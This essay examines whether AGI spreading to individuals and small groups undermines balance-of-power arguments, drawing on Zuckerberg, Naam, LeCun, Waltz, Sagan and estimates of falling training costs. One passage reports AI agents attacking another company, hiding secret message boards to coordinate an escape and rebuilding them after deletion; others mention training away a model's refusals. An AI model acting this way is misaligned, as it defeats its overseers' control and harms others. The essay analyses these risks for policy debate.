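# The spread of AGI to small groups and individuals, and what it does to balance-of-power arguments about AI risk

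## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a skilled human can. People who expect AGI disagree about who should have it. One long-standing view is that the world will be safest if many parties have it, because each can then resist or punish any other that turns aggressive. This arrangement is usually called a balance of power, meaning a distribution of capabilities in which no party can dominate the rest. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, restated the view in an August 2026 essay. The newsletter Platformer quotes him as writing that people and institutions with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other".

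The opposing argument grants a good deal of this. A handful of states and large firms might well keep one another in check, since each can see roughly what the others have and each has plenty to lose. The worry is about small actors, meaning individuals, and groups without the resources of a state or large firm. Once they hold AGI too, threats of retaliation have to work on people whom nobody has identified, including a few who don't care whether they survive. Laid out in steps, the argument has five premises:

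1. States and large firms build AGI.
2. Within years, small actors can build it too, or run it.
3. Much of this AGI obeys its owner.
4. Some of the attacks it makes possible are cheap to mount and hard to stop.
5. Deterrence and monitoring that work on a few holders fail on many.

If all five premises hold, a balance of power among the large holders of AGI does not make the world safe. It doesn't follow that disaster is certain or that one government should own every AGI. Someone could accept all five premises and still think concentrated power is a worse danger than the spread of AGI.

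Few people dispute premise 1. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a race among a handful of massive private companies, and that is a fair picture of the field.

Premise 2 concerns the diffusion lag, the time between the first developer reaching a capability and a given class of smaller actor having it. "Within years" is vague, and a firmer figure requires extrapolating from earlier, weaker systems. Scaling laws also give a good reason to doubt the premise altogether. These are measured regularities that link a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, and they imply that more intelligence takes more resources. *All Watched Over* (2026) concludes that AI is moving in the opposite direction from the computers of the 1970s, with bigger systems housed in ever larger data centres. If that continues, an individual with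 a home computer will fall further behind every year.

Premise 4 concerns the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by an attacker. Suppose it takes $100 million to block an attack that costs $1 million. A large state could still afford the defence, because it can outspend a lone attacker by far more than a hundred to one. So the premise requires at least one kind of attack that stays hard to stop even when the defender is vastly richer.

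In premise 5, deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Monitoring means noticing preparations for an attack in time. A government that wants to monitor six rival laboratories already knows where they are, but if anyone with a suitable computer could be a rival, it first has to find its rivals.

### What the terms mean

"Human performance on virtually every intellectual task", a phrase from OpenAI's founding statement (2015), is a good enough definition of AGI. A system that could do the work of both a competent tax lawyer and a competent virologist would qualify, but a program that beats every grandmaster at chess and does nothing else would not.

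Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, a stronger condition than AGI. Writers on this subject shift between the two terms, even though the threats differ. A terrorist with AGI has something like a staff of capable assistants, as many as his hardware can run, while one with a superintelligence may have weapons that no human has thought of. Evidence that small actors will get AGI therefore doesn't yet support the claim that they will get such weapons.

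A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the parameters it learns in training. A developer who releases a model with open weights lets people download them, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and alter it. Meta did this in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a family of models designed to run on a laptop, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). People often call such models "open source", although truly open source software discloses more (TechCentral.ie, *Zuckerberg puts quest for superintelligence at centre of personal vision*, 2026). The weights matter most to the question of who can misuse a model.

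The argument depends on the difference between two meanings of "alignment." *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* distinguishes AI that behaves as intended (intent alignment) from AI that acts in accordance with someone's values (value alignment). Intent-aligned AI tries to do whatever its user or owner wants. From here on, "value-aligned" describes AI that acts on broadly good values and may refuse its owner. If the owner asks for a program that will shut down a hospital's computers, the intent-aligned system writes it and the value-aligned one declines.

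Premise 3 assumes that intent alignment has succeeded, so each AGI does what its owner says. The danger therefore comes from the owner, whereas in the usual account of AI risk it comes from a machine that escapes its makers' control. The same essay warns that when companies call a model aligned, they are reporting their own judgement without convincing proof, so nobody can certify today that the AGIs of premise 3 would obey. That uncertainty does little to support wide distribution, because a world with millions of AGIs would hardly be safer if they obeyed no one.

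### Four ways of having AGI

A small actor "having" AGI can mean at least four different abilities, though people speak of it as one condition. The abilities differ in who can deny them to the actor.

The weakest sense of having AGI is using it through a company's service. The company runs the model on its own machines, so it can read requests, refuse some of them, keep records for the police and close accounts. A billion people could have AGI in this sense while the number of parties that control one stays at five. That would be wide access without proliferation, if proliferation means growth in the number of independent parties that can build AGI or run it without another party's permission.

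Someone who runs a copy of the weights on their own hardware needs no account, and the developer can't see what they ask or take the model back. Muse Glimmer, which runs on a laptop, is an example, though it is little evidence of what an AGI would require. If AGI needs a room full of specialised chips, a copy of the weights is much less useful to someone without them.

The holder of a copy can also alter it. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* explains that developers can download open models to "use and modify them", and modifying can mean further training on whatever the new holder chooses, such as a dialect or a branch of chemistry. The holder might also try to train away the model's refusals. This possibility connects premises 2 and 3, because a developer may release a value-aligned model with the best intentions, but those intentions stop mattering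 if the holder can turn it into an intent-aligned one.

Another ability is training a new model, which takes data, a great many chips, electricity and skilled people. The point about ever larger data centres in *All Watched Over* is a strong reason to doubt that small actors will have this ability. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they will run or alter a copy, because one very expensive training run produces a file that is cheap to copy. This is why Premise 2 is worded "build or run". Small actors might get AGI because building it becomes cheaper, or because they obtain a model that someone richer has already built, and the argument requires only one of these to happen.

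People who call for "AI for everyone" seldom say which of the four they mean. Those who mean access through a service may not disagree with the argument.

### How the argument developed

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose founders presented wide access to AI as a form of protection. OpenAI said in its launch statement that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted that wording on launch day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. OpenAI's website now carries the sentence without "safely". It isn't clear when the wording changed, but at least one critic quoted a version without the word within a week of the launch.

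That critic was Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He quoted part of an interview by the journalist Steven Levy with OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few. Levy asked whether this might empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that humanity already keeps its Dr. Evils in check because most humans are good and act together against the rest, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it. So the case for OpenAI was about individuals from the start. Premises 4 and 5 deny Altman's claim that a well-equipped majority would stop a lone villain.

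Alexander replied with a parable. Scientists in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolize the world's uranium and rule by atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T engine, and they send instructions to every household. A small mistake in assembly sets off the bomb and destroys a hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

The bombs in the parable go off by accident, and Alexander was hardly worried about villains. He thought it more likely that nobody would control the first superintelligence, so if a Dr. Evil had real control over it, he wrote, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory". He feared Dr. Amoral, who skips the safety testing and therefore finishes before the careful Dr. Good. If Dr. Good publishes his results as he goes, the least careful developer in the world determines how fast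 development proceeds.

Alexander's objection applies if AI goes from feeble to overwhelming very suddenly (a "hard takeoff", with a month as his example) and is difficult to control. He conceded that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if AI improved slowly and people could adjust it until it cooperated, because there would then probably be many roughly equal AIs. He also observed that nuclear weapons had spread from the United States to countries as different as Israel and North Korea and that things were "pretty okay". The present form of the argument challenges this concession. It is that there can be trouble even with slow progress and obedient machines, because small groups and individuals can hold AGI too, not only countries.

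A blog post from the same month came closer to that form. *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015) asks whether we should let everyone build nuclear bombs on the theory that we are safe so long as more good people than bad have them. The question directly challenges Altman's reliance on a good majority. The analogy is shaky, as its author partly admits. A second bomb doesn't stop the first from exploding, but a defender's AI might find and fix the flaw that an attacker's AI was about to use. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how often this would happen.

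For a while the discussion was mainly about whether researchers should publish. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Alexander in defense of open source AI. His argument depended on how much computing the first human-level AI would require, and was an early version of the doubt about premise 2. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), judged the short-term effects of openness mostly beneficial and the longer-term strategic effects complex. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that people concerned with AI safety disagreed among themselves, and that many feared what would happen if only a few people had the power to create AGI and choose its values.

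The small builder comes to the centre in a short post from 2020. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, considered cases where a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build the safe kind. She thought this especially likely if:

- safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI;
- software, rather than computing power, is what holds progress back;
- the computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is the more straightforward extension of existing techniques;
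- organisations can't keep their software secret for long, whether through poor security or because someone extorts it from their researchers.

Bergal's evidence came from machine learning at the time, when large organisations made most of the advances and smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. She also mentioned a variant, close to premise 4, in which safe AGI comes first but can't protect the world from the unsafe AGI that soon follows. She was unsure whether any of this deserved its own category, and had the impression that people paid more attention to failures among a small number of actors, such as arms races.

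Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states confidently in the fourth point of his *AGI Ruin* (2022) that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five other actors can too. He doesn't derive either number, and MIRI's later revision, also titled *AGI Ruin*, repeats both unchanged. These numbers alone don't weaken the case for balance much, because six is still a small number of actors. His next claim weakens it more. He says that over time, "increasingly weak actors" with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power become able to build AGI. In his view, if all the powerful actors agree to hold back, they only delay this unless both hardware and software progress stop completely worldwide.

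Yudkowsky concluded that whoever gets AGI first must carry out a "pivotal act", a single action that prevents others from building dangerous AGI. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, though he says he chose it to convey the scale of the task and doesn't recommend it. If nobody acted, he imagines that Facebook's AI laboratory would come next after six months, or, if someone stopped Facebook, "some eager open-source collaborative" after a year. The collaborative is a small actor, or close to one. But the systems he imagines are superintelligent and can design molecular machines and trick a human into assembling the first of them. They kill everyone because their makers failed to align them, so his version of the argument doesn't use premise 3.

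In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steven Byrnes asked whether well-behaved AGIs could protect everyone from badly behaved ones. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) starts from the assumption that AGIs do what their owners tell them and that their number keeps growing. Their owners are then in a many-player game where whoever strikes first probably wins. In a later comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Herd wrote that nonproliferation or a benevolent takeover is probably the only strategy viable in the long term. Nonproliferation could still leave a few states balancing one another. Even a benevolent takeover would give someone the dominance that Musk and Altman said they had founded OpenAI to prevent.

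## The case for safety through a balance of power, and what it assumes

Mark Zuckerberg shares Musk and Altman's fear of a single dominant owner. He starts from that fear in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which he published on 10 August 2026. He writes about superintelligence, but most of his reasoning would also apply to AGI.

Zuckerberg first argues against what he takes to be other laboratories' approach to safety, the hope that with enough time they can perfect a single superintelligence that is good to everybody. He doubts that any amount of time would be enough, because people want incompatible things. If one town wants an airport and the next town wants quiet, an AI that settles the matter has to favour one of them, and the other has little reason to call it benevolent. He also argues that hoping an absolute power will be kind has not worked out well in the past.

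His alternative is to give everyone a superintelligence and let their competing interests check one another, much as he thinks they do in a democracy. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when he was in the wrong. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford much better counsel. He reasons the same way about computer security. One person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, it would help repair the flaws in every system, making the world more secure than it is today.

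Zuckerberg doesn't claim this is free of risk. He wants laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that engineers can repair critical systems early, and he wants governments to limit the physical production of harmful materials. But in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others talk about.

The point about incompatible values is a good argument against putting one AI in charge of everything, but a weaker one for giving everybody an AI, because having six or fifty AIs would also avoid putting one in charge. People who disagree about an airport mostly agree that nobody should release smallpox, so an AI could refuse to help with a release without taking sides on the airport. Zuckerberg himself says there are "important legal and safety boundaries" on what a personal agent should do.

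The analogy to lawyers is also of limited help. Equally capable lawyers make a lawsuit fairer because a process already exists in which two named parties argue in turn before a judge, who can make the loser pay. Someone who wants to poison a reservoir can act without going through any such process. The computer security example is much closer to a real attack, but its conclusion depends on defenders repairing a flaw before an attacker uses it, including in a hospital whose computers nobody has updated for years. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to settle the matter by making most of the world's code verifiably secure. That could well be right, but it doesn't cover the time before then.

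### Naam and LeCun

In *Plural AI*, Ramez Naam (2026), a computer scientist and science fiction writer, argues that AI should be compared to the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone, not to nuclear weapons. He quotes a papal document of 1501 in which Alexander VI conceded that printing could circulate useful books but concluded that the presses needed full control. Naam thinks the pope was right to fear printing, but only because it threatened the Church. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, moved to the United States at three, and grew up on family stories about a government that routinely lied.

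Naam's case for safety is mostly about defenders. People who run their own sites and networks need good tools to secure them, and wide access provides those tools. He concedes that attackers adapt faster and expects break-ins to get worse in the near term, but he thinks software favours the defender in the long run. He also notes that many of today's attackers use closed commercial models that they have tricked into misbehaving, so keeping the weights secret did not prevent those attacks.

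Naam's *Two AI Futures to Choose From* contrasts a "Singleton" world, where one extremely powerful AI keeps everyone safe, with a "Plural" world of many models and broad access. He expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world. But he puts the burden of proof on the singleton side, because the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history, while the fear of runaway AI rests on thought experiments. One reader commented on the essay that diversity isn't automatically good, giving a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as an example.

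Naam is right that tyranny has the longer record. But the history of the printing press is reassuring about AI only if AI, like the press, can't be used to kill a million people, and the two sides disagree about whether it can. There are also options between one AI and an AI for everybody. Naam says that competition between several companies with closed weights is "substantially better" than a single laboratory, and that open weights add a further benefit. Someone worried about small actors could accept competition between companies but reject open weights.

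When his interviewers asked what evidence would change his mind, Naam said he would have to really believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". That condition concerns a model acting alone, but the argument about small actors concerns a model that follows the instructions of a person who wants to cause a disaster. Evidence of that danger could accumulate without meeting his condition.

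Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, gave a short version of the case to TIME in January 2024. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and now chairs a startup, AMI Labs, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). He told TIME that society should open the technology up as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". Then "it's my good AI against your bad AI", he said, and smarter good AIs would take down the bad ones as police and armies do.

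His interviewer pointed out that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, and that nobody would have one in a world of open AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy a gun anywhere. Asked whether that was going well, he said guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI. The comparison seems to weaken his case, because American police are far better armed than any lone gunman and still often arrive after the shooting. The country survives these shootings because one person with a gun can kill only a limited number of people.

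LeCun gives a better example in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024. Suppose a hostile government builds an AI to persuade Americans to vote its way. LeCun says it won't reach the voters because it will have to get past each voter's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will treat the message as spam. This is plausible for propaganda, since every target has an assistant to filter it, but an assistant can't stop a virus from infecting its owner in the same way.

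He also argued in that interview that AI will improve gradually and that any breakthrough will spread very quickly. His example was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which he said others had reproduced within three months. Such quick spread means that no one gets far enough ahead to take over the world, but it also means that the bad guys are only months behind, which supports premise 2. LeCun would presumably answer that they still won't have superior technology, but an attacker doesn't need it if attacking is easier than defending.

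LeCun's deeper concern seems to be who controls what people read. He expects AI to mediate every digital interaction, and in Observer's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025) he compares a choice of AI systems to a choice of newspapers. In November 2026 he accused Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, of hyping the dangers of open models to keep control, and called this "medieval obscurantism". NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reports this alongside Amodei's own statements. Amodei told a Senate hearing in 2023 that once a company releases a model in an uncontrolled manner, it is "entirely out of your hands". He has since said that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. The two men therefore disagree less than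 the insults suggest. A dozen open models that can summarise the news and argue about politics would give LeCun the choice he wants, while Amodei's concern is with models that can do much more harm.

### Equal power or stronger defenders

Zuckerberg uses the phrase "balance of power" for two different claims. In the lawyer example, everyone should have the same thing so that nobody has an edge. Later in Meta's essay, when he turns to cyberattacks and bioterrorism, he writes that whoever protects society against attackers "must always have a greater balance of power and resources". This second claim calls for superiority, which he expects to come from the defenders having more computing power and sometimes better models.

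The claims can be compatible. Suppose a country has a million citizens with one unit of AI each, and its police have 10,000 units. The police outmatch any single citizen or conspiracy of fewer than 10,000. But all the citizens together outmatch the police by a hundred to one, so the police can't easily enslave the country. This is probably the fairest reading of Zuckerberg, and peaceful countries already work something like this.

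In that country, though, the 10,000 units do most of the holding back of a lone attacker. It makes little difference to him whether each of his neighbours has one unit or none. Naam would object that the neighbours use theirs to secure their own computers, and for computers he has a point. It's harder to see how a neighbour could use his unit against a pathogen. The example also assumes that a person with one unit can do only one unit's worth of harm. If one unit is enough to do something terrible once, the police could still come too late, however much stronger they are.

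A head start in models won't give defenders much of this superiority. Zuckerberg says that rivals copy innovations within months, and that even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable. Most of the superiority would have to come from having more computing power, and somebody would have to decide who counts as a defender and gets it. A government with permanently superior AI is close to what Naam fears. Zuckerberg recognizes this tension and wants the government to have early access while most of the power goes to individuals, but he doesn't say how large the government's margin should be.

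Meta's own releases raise a similar problem. Zuckerberg writes that, as far as control of AI is concerned, the most dangerous scenario is a leading laboratory that trains powerful models and keeps them for itself. He also announces that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releasing a model and review whether each release meets them. This is a sensible precaution, but if the board finds that a powerful model fails the criteria, Meta will create the scenario he warns about by withholding it.

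### The published replies

Platformer answered Zuckerberg with an analogy from the television series *House of the Dragon*. While one family holds nearly all the dragons, it keeps a brutal peace. When the family splits and both sides have dragons, they fight a ruinous civil war. Nobody in the story suggests giving everyone a dragon to make people safer. But in the story even two holders are too many, so the analogy also counts against a balance of power between a few states. Someone who believes in such a balance can use the analogy against giving everyone AGI only by rejecting what it implies about two rival holders.

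Platformer's more serious complaint is that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds the technology, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control it. It also objects that he has no answer to harms that leave no chance to learn from a mistake, such as an engineered pandemic. This isn't quite fair, since he proposes controls on materials and faster approval of new treatments, but those are ordinary public health measures that would be just as useful if only five companies had AI. On biological risk in general, he says that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy", which works when the first example is small.

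Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, asked what made Meta think that it or anyone else could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, hacked other companies (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He wants governments to arrange a pause. His objection applies to one superintelligence as much as to a billion, so it gives no reason to prefer few holders to many. It does count against Zuckerberg's plan, which needs each of the billion agents to serve its owner.

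Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since given a similar warning. In November 2026 he wrote that people might lose control of AI that improves itself without constraint, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He still thought a good outcome was possible, but only if the whole industry left its "default path".

Some critics also see self-interest in Zuckerberg's argument, though this doesn't settle whether it is sound. Platformer notes that his policy proposals, such as faster data centre construction and legal protection for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), closely fit Meta's commercial needs. Its columnist discloses a connection to another AI company, a fiancé who works at Anthropic. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open source AI,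 but objected that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit.

### What a balance of power needs

Zuckerberg compares his plan to democratic government, but in a democracy, courts and police have authority over the people who compete in it. International relations scholars study how rivals restrain one another when no one has authority over them. Hans Morgenthau made the balance of power central to that field after the Second World War, and Kenneth Waltz later became its best-known theorist.

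States live in what Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, calls anarchy, which means only that no authority exists above them. Each has to look after its own security. When one grows threatening, the others can build up their own forces or form an alliance, and a state that expects this has less reason to attack. The reasoning depends on at least five conditions:

- There are few parties. Waltz thought that two great powers were safer than several, because with several it becomes hard to see what is happening, and miscalculation causes wars.
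- They know who the others are. Between two great powers, Waltz wrote, "who is a danger to whom is never in doubt".
- They want to survive.
- They have something to lose, and the others can reach it.
- They can see a threat and answer it in time. For a nuclear state, this means that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to strike back.

Waltz distinguishes deterrence, which discourages an attacker by threatening retaliation, from defence, which does so by making the attack too difficult, as a fortress does. Most of the five conditions are conditions for deterrence. A fortress works just as well against an anonymous or suicidal attacker, whereas a threat to bomb an attacker's capital works only if he has a capital and cares about losing it. So if defence against AI-assisted attacks were strong enough, the number and character of the attackers would hardly matter.

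One of Waltz's points about nuclear weapons weakens the case for a balance of power even among a few large holders of AGI. He thought that nuclear rivals could easily estimate one another's strength because missiles don't fight missiles, so a better missile on one side doesn't make the other side's obsolete. He contrasts this with the British battleship *Dreadnought*, whose long-range, powerful guns greatly reduced the value of older battleships in 1906. Military AI looks more like a battleship, at least in cyber conflict, where one side's system may work directly against the other's. Zuckerberg concedes something similar when he says that a self-improving AI with a fraction of the world's computing power might outweigh everyone else combined.

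### Waltz against Sagan

Waltz concluded from his theory that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons to more states would make war less likely, which shocked many people. States act carelessly when they expect to lose little in a war. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War on scant information because they expected an easy victory. When both sides have nuclear weapons, a government can't win much and might lose everything. Waltz thought any government could see this, including a weak or unpleasant one. According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, he held that a nuclear Iraq would be more cautious than a non-nuclear one. He wrote with some disdain about Westerners who assumed that leaders in poorer countries couldn't make the same simple calculation.

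Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker similarly argued that the chance of a conflict between two states going nuclear falls to zero once all nations have nuclear weapons. This is about as close as the study of nuclear weapons comes to Zuckerberg's position, though their argument covers only nations.

Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in their joint book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, thought the theory left out the people who handle the weapons. In his chapter, "More Will Be Worse", he lists three requirements for stable deterrence. A state that already has the bomb must not attack a rival that is still building one. Both sides must have forces that can survive a first strike. And nobody may set off a weapon by accident or without authority.

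Waltz expected new nuclear states to meet these requirements because doing so is so obviously in their interest. Sagan replied that large military organisations operate the weapons, and they don't always act in the state's interest. They follow fixed routines, neglect information that falls outside their habits, and protect their own budgets and independence. He thought that officers are more inclined than civilians to favour a preventive war, partly because they are trained to judge a war by military victory and leave the aftermath to politicians. Strong civilian control can correct for this, but many of the states likely to get the bomb had military governments or feared a coup. He said the superpowers' survival of the Cold War was "like walking across thin ice", and their having done it once is a poor reason to expect other states to manage it.

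The record so far favors Waltz, because no nuclear war has happened, but it is short and covers few states. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate completely unfair because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. Cimbala (2017) argues in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* that theories like Waltz's omit important aspects of a world with several regional nuclear rivalries. Even a dozen holders are dangerous if Sagan is right, while a dozen states are fairly safe if Waltz is. It is still an open question whether Waltz's reasons apply to anyone other than a state.

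### Nine states, fifty firms, a million people

Nine states have nuclear weapons. If the same nine had AGI and nobody else did, they would meet most of the conditions. There are 36 pairs of rivals among them, and each government has the resources to watch the other eight. They have cities, armies and rulers who want to stay in power. The last condition is the doubtful one, because a sudden advance in AI might make a rival's forces obsolete before the rival could respond.

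Fifty firms make 1,225 pairs, too many for each firm to watch all the others. Firms are easy to find, because they have registered names, headquarters and large electricity bills. It is less clear whether they have enough to lose. Limited liability limits shareholders' losses to what they invested, and a firm close to bankruptcy may feel that it has nothing left to protect. Firms also can't lawfully punish one another. A firm that responded to a theft by knocking out the thief's data centre would be committing a crime, so keeping order among the fifty falls mainly to governments.

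Sagan's worry about accidents already applies to firms. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Platformer attributes the attack to an internal agent that should have been in an isolated test environment. It also reports that OpenAI's agents had set up secret message boards to coordinate their escape, then rebuilt them after OpenAI deleted them. No executive ordered the attack or the escape efforts. OpenAI is among the richest and most closely watched firms in the field, so the other forty-nine are unlikely to do better.

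A million individuals make about 500 billion pairs, and nobody can identify a million rivals, let alone watch them. Most of the million do satisfy the two conditions about motive, because they want to live and have families, homes and jobs to lose. But deterrence has to work on all of them. Suppose one person in 100,000 doesn't care whether he survives. A random group of nine or fifty people would almost certainly include no such person, but a million would include about ten. Threats could also be harder to see in time if personal agents had the private mode Zuckerberg wants, which even Meta couldn't look into.

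The harm that one person could do with a pathogen doesn't depend on how many other people have AGI, so spreading AGI to a million people wouldn't make each of them too small to matter. A remark by Waltz might suggest otherwise. He wrote that in a world of several great powers, nobody can follow events with any certainty, yet the powers are still "too few to make what is happening a matter of indifference". Perhaps a million holders would be enough for indifference, as one wheat farmer is too small to move the price of wheat. But a farmer's influence comes from his share of the crop, which shrinks as the number of farmers grows.

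Supporters of wide distribution can say that nobody expects a million people to deter one another as states do, because people live under governments that will have more AI than they do. This is correct, but it gives up the assumption of equal power and relies entirely on Zuckerberg's other claim, that defenders will always be stronger. Waltz's theory doesn't support that claim, because it describes states with no authority above them to police them.

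Waltz's argument also relied on nuclear weapons spreading slowly. He counted seven nuclear states in 1981, including India and Israel, and thought a doubling within the decade would be surprising. He called the slow spread fortunate because rapid change can be unsettling. He imagined there might someday be "ten or twelve or eighteen" nuclear states. The number has risen by two in 45 years. Governments had decades to build forces that could survive a first strike and to get used to each new nuclear state. If AGI goes from a handful of firms to a million people within a few years, nobody will have that long to adjust.

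## How quickly the cost of building AGI falls

The first AGI will probably cost a great deal to train, but the price of matching an existing AI falls quickly. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) start from these examples and ask who gains when training gets cheaper.

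The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls because chips do more arithmetic per dollar and better algorithms need less arithmetic to reach the same result. Pilz and colleagues describe two consequences. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model that reaches that level. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys a better model.

They illustrate this with three developers with fixed budgets: a large laboratory, a smaller company and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some capability X, such as finding serious flaws in software. After some progress the laboratory can, then the company, and eventually the individual. By the time the individual can, years after the laboratory, the same progress has made the laboratory's models far better, and the individual is still just as far behind.

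The performance effect gives some support to Zuckerberg's expectation that defenders will be stronger than attackers, but greater strength may not be enough to prevent the harm. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model.

The gap between leading and smaller developers can also change. It shrinks on tasks that leave little room for improvement. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a laboratory that spends a thousand times more on the problem gains almost nothing. Leading developers can widen the gap by raising their spending. GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI up to $100 million in 2023, about twenty times as much as GPT-3, and very few individuals can increase their budgets that much.

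### From a billion dollars to a million

Suppose the first developer spends C on the training run that produces AGI, and the cost of repeating the result then falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it costs C/g^t. A small actor with a budget of B can afford it once C/g^t has fallen to B, which happens after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If C is $1 billion, the formula gives these waiting times:

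| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Years until $1 million is enough | Years until $10,000 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows what the first AGI will cost or whether g will stay constant. A small company, a rich individual or a well-funded cult could afford a million dollars, and a great many people could afford ten thousand. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, considers a more extreme case, in which one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

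An error in C has little effect on the waits. If the first AGI costs $10 billion, every wait in the g = 6 row is only 1.3 years longer. The value of g matters much more, since the million-dollar actor waits almost four times as long at g = 3 as at g = 60.

C also depends on when AGI arrives. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Chip performance per dollar grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on those runs has to grow almost fourfold a year. If that trend continues and AGI arrives a year later than expected, the first developer will have spent about four times as much on it, and the small actor will wait about nine months longer at g = 6.

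### Where the estimates of g come from

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It also measures computing rather than money, so converting it to cost means multiplying by the improvement in chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts this at about 1.3 times a year, so a threefold yearly fall in computing becomes nearly a fourfold yearly fall in cost. That agrees well with a Center for a New American Security projection that training costs would fall about a thousandfold in five years, cited in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024).

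The figure of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Several of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, go out of date quickly, which makes it hard to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2025. To get around this, they fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

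capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much a model gains from extra computing and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To estimate k they needed models that differed in size but shared a training recipe, and they found three such families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

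The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve models. The three families give yearly falls by factors of 4, 5 and 20. Ho and colleagues report a range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate was 9. They also assumed that progress is equally fast for small and large training runs, because they didn't have enough data to test this.

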